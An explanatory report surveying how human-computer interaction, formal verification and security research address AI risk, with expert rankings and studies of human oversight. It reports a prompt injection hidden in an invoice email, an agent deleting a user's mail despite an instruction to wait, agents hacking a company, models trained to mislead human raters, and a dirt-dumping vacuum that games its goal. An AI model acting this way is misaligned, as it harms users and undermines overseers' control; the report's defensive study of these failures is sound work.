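# Human-Computer Interaction, Formal Verification and Computer Security as Means of Understanding and Reducing AI Risk

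## What do the three fields study, and what has each to do with AI risk?

Human-computer interaction (HCI), formal verification and computer security are branches of computer science that predate the AI systems now in use. HCI studies how people and machines perform together, including what people understand of a system, how they direct it, and whether they notice when it goes wrong. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case the proof covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Computer security studies what happens when somebody tries to make a system fail, and how to build systems that withstand the attempt.

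Researchers have proposed using methods from each field to reduce the risks of AI. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*, Hager, Bryant and colleagues (2017) looked to HCI for ways to explain an AI system's results to people and to help them understand the values and preferences that an automated system assumes. They looked to formal methods for proofs about programs and for monitors that check a system as it runs, and to security for defences against attacks specific to machine learning, such as adding corrupt examples to a system's training data.

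The three fields overlap. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), a ten-year research vision for the US National Science Foundation's security programme, lists both formal methods and human-centred research as security topics. In practice, the fields differ mostly in the questions researchers start from and the kinds of answers they accept.

### How a language model acquires its behaviour

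Most of the AI systems at issue are built around a language model, whose behaviour developers train rather than write line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the process. Developers start with a network of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through the network, typically with the task of predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and penalise the rest. Finally, they connect the model to other software. If that software lets the system take actions, such as running code or sending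 email, the result is an AI agent.

No one writes down what the model should do when a particular email arrives. An engineer reviewing ordinary software can find the lines responsible for a behaviour and compare them with the requirement. A model has billions of weights instead, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that learned components "are specified by their training data", but this is very different from a specification in the verifier's sense. The training goal is also only a stand-in for what the developers want. As Bengio and colleagues point out, predicting the next word only partly aligns with being accurate and helpful.

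Reviewers usually check software by tracing each requirement to code and then testing the code. This method does not apply directly to an AI model, but it does apply to the conventional software around the model, such as the mail program, the payment service and the code that decides whether a request from the model goes through. Much of the research on making agents safe uses this difference.

### Four kinds of risk

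Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and they count loss of control as a malfunction. A slightly different division is more useful for the three fields.

A malfunction is a failure that nobody intended or provoked, such as invented legal precedents or faulty code. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Misuse occurs when a person uses a working system to do harm, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Harm to users occurs when a system does roughly what its makers built it to do but leaves the people using it worse off. For instance, early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence is good reason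 to reject it.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, using evidence published before December 2025. The following summer, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. That incident makes the February judgement look dated, although it does not by itself meet the definition of loss of control.

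### An agent with a mailbox and a payment card

One example is an AI agent that manages a person's email. It reads whatever arrives, sends replies, and pays bills. Its owner has told it to handle routine matters and ask first about anything unusual.

Such agents are now consumer products. OpenAI launched its "dots" in September 2026, less than a month after Meta released an agent called Muse that manages email and books travel. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a dot that detected that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the user approved. OpenAI added a payment feature in November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that on December 2 the company began extending dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

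AI agents also go wrong. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The probable cause was the size of the mailbox. A model can take only so much text into account at once, so an agent in a long session compresses earlier material to make room (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). An instruction that exists only in that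 text can be lost when the agent compresses it.

### Can the owner supervise it?

An HCI researcher would start with Yue and her phone, and ask whether the owner can see what the agent is about to do, judge whether it is right, and stop it in time. This is the problem of human oversight, which means a person reviewing, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. A stop button that works only from another room is a flaw in the design of the oversight, regardless of any flaws in the model.

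It is harder to decide how often the agent should ask. If it asks about everything, the owner may start approving without reading, but if it rarely asks, more happens unseen. OpenAI said its December update made dots less likely to ask for permission that the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. Inspecting the software cannot show whether owners then read the remaining requests more carefully, because that depends on how people behave.

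### Can it ever break the rules?

A verification researcher would want to know whether any sequence of incoming messages, however odd, could lead to money leaving the account without the owner's approval. Testing cannot answer that, because a tester tries only some of the possible cases. Hager and colleagues use the classic example of the first version of Intel's Pentium processor, which in very rare circumstances divided two numbers wrongly. The error cost Intel $475 million. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ different pairs, far too many to try. Intel then developed tools to establish that its arithmetic circuits are correct for all possible data.

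A proof can cover every case because it reasons from the structure the cases share instead of checking them one by one. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, because any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, with *a* and *b* whole numbers, and 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A proof about software works the same way, and its conclusion has a standard form: *if assumptions A hold, then for every input x in the set X, the system's behaviour on x satisfies specification S*. *A* includes the trusted base, which is the definitions, hardware and software that the proof assumes are correct without checking them.

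Test results, by contrast, support only statistical claims. If an agent handles *n* independent emails without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, drops to 0.05 when *p* is near 3/*n*. An agent that handles 3,000 emails without a failure could therefore still fail on one in a thousand. Even this bound holds only if later emails resemble the earlier ones. Yue's real inbox was much larger than her test inbox, and the difference apparently mattered.

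For the email agent, the payment service is a better target for proof than the model, since the National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to large language models. If the payment code refuses every request that lacks fresh approval from the owner, it will block unapproved payments regardless of what the model has forgotten. This is an example of runtime enforcement, which means checking each action as the system runs and blocking those that break a rule. OpenAI's payment feature seems to work this way. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that every purchase needs a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan, and that the shop receives a substitute token instead of the card details.

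A system can satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a proof shows that an agent never makes a payment above $500 without approval. The agent could still settle a false $2,000 bill without approval by making five payments of $400. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what people want. (Usage varies; the National Academies explain verification as "validating that the system meets specified requirements".) Proof cannot replace validation, because nothing can be proved about what the owner wants until somebody writes it down in mathematical form. Finding out what people want, and whether a written rule captures it, is partly an HCI problem.

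### What can a stranger make it do?

Anyone with the owner's address can send an email to the inbox. A security researcher would ask what a sender could get the agent to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports an example from the security firm Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden text instructing the AI summarising it to add a fake priority task changing a supplier's payment details. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows against its user's wishes.

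A payment that an attacker causes an agent to make might look the same as one the agent made by mistake, but the defences differ. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the recipient computes it again. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But a forger can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so to stop forgery the sender and recipient need a code that depends on a secret key.

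The same contrast changes what a failure rate means. Suppose one email in ten million would cause the agent to pay a stranger. An owner who gets a hundred emails a day would receive one by chance about every 270 years on average, but an attacker who discovers such an email can simply send it. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, an explicit statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what must be protected. Here the attacker might be anyone who can send the owner any text but has no access to the owner's phone, and the owner's money and private correspondence would need protection.

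Accidents and attacks can overlap. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security breach that causes the kind of harm safety engineers work to prevent. A safety flaw can also make an attack easier. An agent that is inherently too trusting is flawed even when there is no attacker, and the same flaw makes it easier to manipulate.

### What would count as evidence

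Claims about people need to be tested with controlled experiments. Researchers might randomly give half of a group of users an approval screen that highlights any change in a payee's bank details and give the other half a plain one. They would then mix wrong payments in with right ones and count how many wrong payments each group approves. Because the users are assigned at random, any difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the screen. The researchers would also need to count the correct payments that users refused, because a user who rejects every payment will catch every error. The usual worry about such studies is that participants expect mistakes and so check more carefully than users do at home.

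A checked proof is much stronger evidence, but for a much narrower claim. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. They still have to examine the specification and the assumptions. For example, a proof that no payment leaves without approval may depend on the approval coming from the owner's own phone and on the operating system keeping other programs out of the payment service. If either assumption is false, money may be stolen even though the proof is valid.

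The informative test of a defence against attackers is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. A filter that blocks every hidden instruction on last year's list may fail against someone who has read how it works. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence always holds, but if the defence survives, that shows only that these attackers did not get through with the time and attempts they had. A result is therefore hard to interpret if it omits the attackers' effort.

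Owners ultimately want fewer incidents in use, and test performance before deployment is a weak guide to how many will occur. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which developers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable versions.

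Records of real incidents avoid that problem but have others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, which lists Yue's accident as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). But Yue had announced the accident herself, in a post that drew close to 10 million views, and most people who lose some email do not announce it. Counts also rise when companies start looking for incidents. An Axios reporter told CBS News in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI might be investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. With millions of people adopting agents in a single autumn, the yearly total could rise even as each agent became safer. A more useful figure would be incidents per million payments or per million emails handled.

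## Who proposed them as answers to AI risk, and how do experts rank them?

In 2015 several well-known people, mostly from outside computer science, were warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The AI researchers Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) doubted in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that a machine could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement, because they thought the idea conflicted with known limits on learning and reasoning algorithms. They still wanted researchers to study loss of control, however remote it seemed, but asked them to concentrate on five nearer-term classes of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, misread instructions, shared autonomy and the economic effects of automation.

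Dietterich and Horvitz illustrate a misread instruction with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 mph. In shared autonomy, control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. Airline accidents had already happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation. Dietterich and Horvitz also pointed out that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous if given access to financial markets or weapons without careful oversight. They ended by asking for more work on "software quality, cybersecurity, and human-computer collaboration", which are roughly the three fields in this report.

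*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the technical problems into four areas: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security (preventing manipulation by outsiders) and control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on an earlier draft of the article.

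Russell and colleagues illustrate the gap between verification and validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can meet the requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. They also point out that when a system rewrites itself, Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious way for each version to prove its successor reliable.

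Horvitz also co-wrote the 2017 paper by Hager and colleagues, who argued that AI needs progress in nearly every part of computer science, including hardware and programming languages. They expected fairly little from verification in open environments because nobody can foresee every situation a self-driving car will meet, though they thought it may be possible to prove that the car stays within specific bounds. As an example of a security risk, they imagined thieves stopping a driverless armoured truck by creating conditions that its training never covered.

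Machine learning researchers were meanwhile writing their own agendas, which gave the three fields a smaller place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was about accidents, such as a system damaging its surroundings while pursuing its goal. It listed security among related topics and noted that formal verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning. In 2020 Critch and Krueger included formal verification among 29 research directions, and organised the list around whether people can understand, instruct and control the systems to which they delegate work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave security a more central place than the 2016 paper had, by making resistance to adversaries a core problem and adding the use of machine learning for cyber defence. Neither the 2016 nor the 2021 agenda had a heading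 for the study of people.

### The Singapore Consensus

The broadest current agenda comes from a scientific meeting that Singapore has hosted twice. The first meeting, in April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) wrote it up in *Singapore Consensus*. The second, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Russell and Tegmark helped steer both.

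The 2025 edition had three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which the 2025 edition covered in a single paragraph. The new part covers monitoring how AI is used across society, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure such as identity credentials for AI agents. Casper and Mindermann attribute the change to growing misuse and malfunctions, which convinced them that prevention alone was insufficient. They also estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

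Formal verification gets less space in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 one, but the technical judgement has hardly changed. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues gave a separate section to "guaranteed safety by design", with three approaches: turning what a network has learned into verified code, building verifiable models of how a system affects its environment, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts. The 2026 edition covers all three in one sentence, and Casper and Mindermann describe quantitative verification methods as neither common nor practical for the most capable AI systems. Both editions warn that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about how these systems behave. Both also leave room for proofs about AI-written code, the software around a model, and measures to contain it.

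The 2025 edition also had paragraphs on human oversight, covering off-switches, procedures for overriding a system, and how human speed and attention limit supervision. The main 2026 report drops them, but a companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including interruptibility, legibility, human oversight and least privilege (the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires). The 2026 priorities also give more attention to users' mental health and recommend trials with gradual release, as for new medicines. The contributors include Summer Yue of Meta, whose AI agent had deleted her email three months before the meeting.

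The two reports are limited evidence of what experts want. They list priorities without ranking them, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that contributors disagreed about the order. The reports also use "verification" broadly, to include attacking a system to find its weaknesses and studying its internal workings, so the support for verification expressed in Singapore is not necessarily support for proof. Both reports add that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. If that is right, stronger incentives to use those methods may reduce harm sooner than new research of any kind.

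### A survey of 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked for a ranking. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each score and multiplied the two averages, for a maximum of 25.

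Tests and forecasts of what AI systems can do scored highest. Six of the top ten areas involved evaluating dangerous capabilities, and the top one was predicting which abilities appear as models grow. Monitoring AI agents came fourth. Several areas of security engineering scored just as high on importance, but respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in them.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters (importance, tractability) |
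|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3, 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9, 9 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.68 | 7, 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4, 4 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 7, 6 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4, 4 |
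| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 4, 4 |

(Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data and model weights protected while a computer is working on them.)

The last column is a reason to treat the ranking with caution. The survey produced 546 assessments, or about five per area, and O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. Only three people scored the importance of the top area. If two of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth.

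A larger sample would still leave the areas hard to compare, because different people rated different areas. The organisers recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and told respondents to stick to what they knew. This brought in expertise, but many areas were probably judged by people who had chosen to work on them. The difference between a 4.5 from one group and a 4.0 from another may reflect how enthusiastic the groups are. The responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias. The gap between importance and tractability within a single area is more informative, since mostly the same people gave both scores. By that measure, respondents do seem to doubt the tractability of security engineering, though they were judging what $10 million could achieve in two years.

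The survey covers very little HCI. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research, which studies how technology and people affect each other. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science. The survey defined even the area on overseeing agents as building automated tools, so nobody rated studies of whether a person can supervise an agent.

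### A ranking by security specialists

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the AI security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations, gives a ranking on a narrower subject. The researchers invited 30 people to be interviewed, held five interviews, and used them to draft a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and scored each project's importance. Seven others estimated how much effort the projects would take. Finally, the researchers assessed how much work was already under way and combined all of this into a measure of cost-effectiveness.

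A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth, a good result on a list that began with 60 candidates. It missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, as did confidential computing, which ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights, which ranked eighth. An online collection of security guidance and tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only information sharing and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents made both top tens.

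This fits the earlier survey. Two groups, recruited in different ways and using different scales, thought that protecting the systems around AI models was important and expensive. Their agreement is more informative than the exact order of either list, although both samples were small and drew on people already working on AI risk.

The ninth-placed project is also narrower than its name might suggest. Gekker and colleagues want to prove properties of the conventional software around the model, for example that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that limits on sending data out always hold. They want such proofs because agents may become too numerous and too fast for people to watch, and might look for weaknesses in the systems that host them. However, they overstate what verification can do when they say it guarantees that systems "behave exactly as intended", since a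 proof covers only the written specification.

HCI appears in this ranking under another name, as the third most important project, a permission framework for AI agents. Such a framework consists of rules and software that decide what an agent may do and when it must ask. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who have to approve large numbers of requests will tire and start approving automatically. They expect reviewers' attention to become the scarce resource and recommend research on how to show a reviewer the riskiest part of a request. A company with thousands of agents would face the same problem as the owner of the email agent that asks too often. Using a second AI agent as the reviewer would save attention, but agents with similar training may make the same mistakes. Gekker and colleagues therefore prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification as independent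 checks.

So one project needs all three fields, but the workshop's organisers recorded no participant as a specialist in human-computer interaction. They classed eight participants as experts in cybersecurity and AI, three as experts in AI policy and national security, and three as both. A group like this can recognise that approval fatigue matters, but it is less likely to know which remedies have already failed in aviation or medicine.

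### Conflicts of interest

Three of the writers, Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The resulting recommendations include standards for testing AI companies' security by simulated attack, which came second in cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing those companies, which came seventh in importance. Another writer, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. According to the published disclosure, both companies could benefit if people follow the recommendations, and formal verification is among those close to Watertight AI's business.

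RAND gave its peer reviewers the disclosure and asked them to check whether the method could favour the companies. The importance scores also came from the workshop participants, which limits the writers' influence on them. The cost-effectiveness scores are more open to bias because they depend partly on the research team's own assessment of how much work already exists in each area, and a team that sells a service may sincerely believe that there is too little of it. The recommendation on simulated attacks scored well on cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance. That does not show bias, but it is a reason for researchers with no commercial interest to try to replicate the result.

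Academic researchers also have a stake in the rankings, because those asked which research deserves another $10 million could receive some of it. When O'Brien and colleagues invited comments on the most popular areas, five of the 31 people who had favoured those areas said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented researchers. They may well be right, but they are also among the researchers whom that funding would support.

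### Public funding

Governments have put fairly small sums into research that spans these fields. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. According to its call for proposals, proving a learned component safe for every possible input may be impossible, so the funders asked for guarantees based on systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders, for research in subjects that include cryptography and cognitive science. Some other public programmes are more specialised. Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, concentrates on formal guarantees, and an earlier programme at the US defence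 research agency DARPA concentrated on explainable AI.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy alone had granted $25 million for measuring what AI agents can do, and in 2025 planned to spend $40 million across 21 research topics. Private funding for evaluation, the kind of work their respondents rated highest, was therefore already larger than either general public programme.

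By contrast, judging by the survey, the American and British programmes are probably too small for the security engineering that respondents considered important and hard, such as protecting model weights or securing a supply chain. Each programme is worth roughly $20 million, twice the survey's $10 million unit, and that money is spread over many projects. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years. AI companies have reason to pay for some of this work themselves, since their models cost so much to develop. But Gekker and colleagues argue that defending against a hostile state costs more than any single company can justify commercially, and they want governments to share the cost.

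## Can people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Many plans for safe AI depend on a person noticing when something has gone wrong. Psychologists have studied people in this position for more than 30 years, at first in simulated cockpits. They had identified most of the reasons reviewers miss errors well before language models existed.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events on the gauges and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time,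 although they knew the gauges were reliable.

Attention also falls when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People also miss more errors when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people three flight tasks at once and let automation handle one of them. People noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 80% when its reliability kept changing.

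Both of these conditions hold when an AI agent rarely fails and its owner is busy with something else. Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to tell good work from bad, and ordinary post-training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF (training on human ratings) to reward models for answers that people were likely to approve, then gave people a few minutes to judge the results. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long text and by 18% for programming.

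*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which all of these difficulties appeared. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests missed. Although the programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the tests missed. In 79% of the cases where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

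Skill in Python helped programmers catch mistakes, but frequent use of AI agents did not. A visible failure made them more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the direction of the effect agrees with the older research.

### What does the person add?

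A team of a person and a machine is complementary if it does better than either would alone. Suppose a person gets 80% of cases right, an AI gets 90% right, and the person using the AI gets 86% right. The AI has helped the person, but the team is not complementary because the AI would have done better alone.

Complementarity is hard to reach with an accurate AI because the reviewer sees far more right answers than errors. Out of 1,000 cases, this AI gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 of those errors but overturns 80 right answers leaves 140 errors, which gives the team's accuracy of 86%. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. The team beats the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*. With a 90% accurate AI, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error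 as to overturn a right answer. With a 99% accurate AI, the ratio must exceed 99.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, teams did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

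Teams' average effect was negative on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and positive on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images (*g* = 0.19). The creative average came from only 34 comparisons, and the gain might be due to chance.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the underlying studies used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI.

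*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters measured the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

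People may still be useful as reviewers of AI systems that outperform them. These averages weight every error equally, but an overseer is mainly there to prevent the worst ones. A reviewer who slows down routine payments and occasionally refuses a good one lowers the average, but she may be worth having if she stops a payment that would have emptied the account. The analyses do undermine the common assumption that adding a person to a good system makes its decisions more accurate.

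### Explanations, confidence and forced thinking

In principle, a reviewer who can see why a system gave an answer can reject answers that rest on bad reasons. DARPA funded work on this idea from 2017 to 2021 through its explainable AI programme. Researchers built systems that, for example, highlighted the parts of an image or sentence that had most affected a decision. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. However, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse.

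In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested human-AI teams on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Teams were somewhat more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added nothing to what people gained from seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) treat this history as a warning to AI safety researchers, because a whole field had developed its methods assuming that transparency helps and only later tested that assumption on people.

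Explanations can help people catch an AI system's mistakes if they make its answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposed route easy to verify. By contrast, a list of the words that influenced a classifier does little to show whether the classifier's answer is true.

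The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected teams' performance. In the 2026 update, people gained more from an AI that provided an explanation. One possible reason is that explanations written by a language model contain more that a reader can check. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

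Showing an AI's confidence can help people decide when to trust it without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict a person's income from census data with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more when it showed high confidence, but their final answers were no more accurate. They tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so their own judgment was often no better when it was unsure.

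Cognitive forcing targets the reviewer's habits. The interface makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first or adding a delay. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs on 199 people choosing ingredient substitutions for meals. People followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they simply saw an explanation, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But people also liked these designs less, which gives a company selling an email agent a reason not to use them.

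*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses this kind of experience into 18 rules for designers, such as making clear how well a system works and making it easy to dismiss or correct. Forty-nine designers checked the rules against 20 products. This showed that designers could understand and apply the rules, but it did not measure whether people catch more errors when using a product that follows them.

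### A second AI as critic or debater

If reviewers cannot judge an answer, another AI might help by pointing out its flaws, as long as checking a specific objection is easier than finding the flaw unaided. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people caught about 50% more flaws in text summaries when shown a model's criticisms of them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

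In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. Early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments and counter-arguments about difficult reading questions and found that these did not help them answer (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

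Longer debates did better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) tested debates between people who could read and quote a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help, and were also more accurate than judges who heard from one AI adviser.

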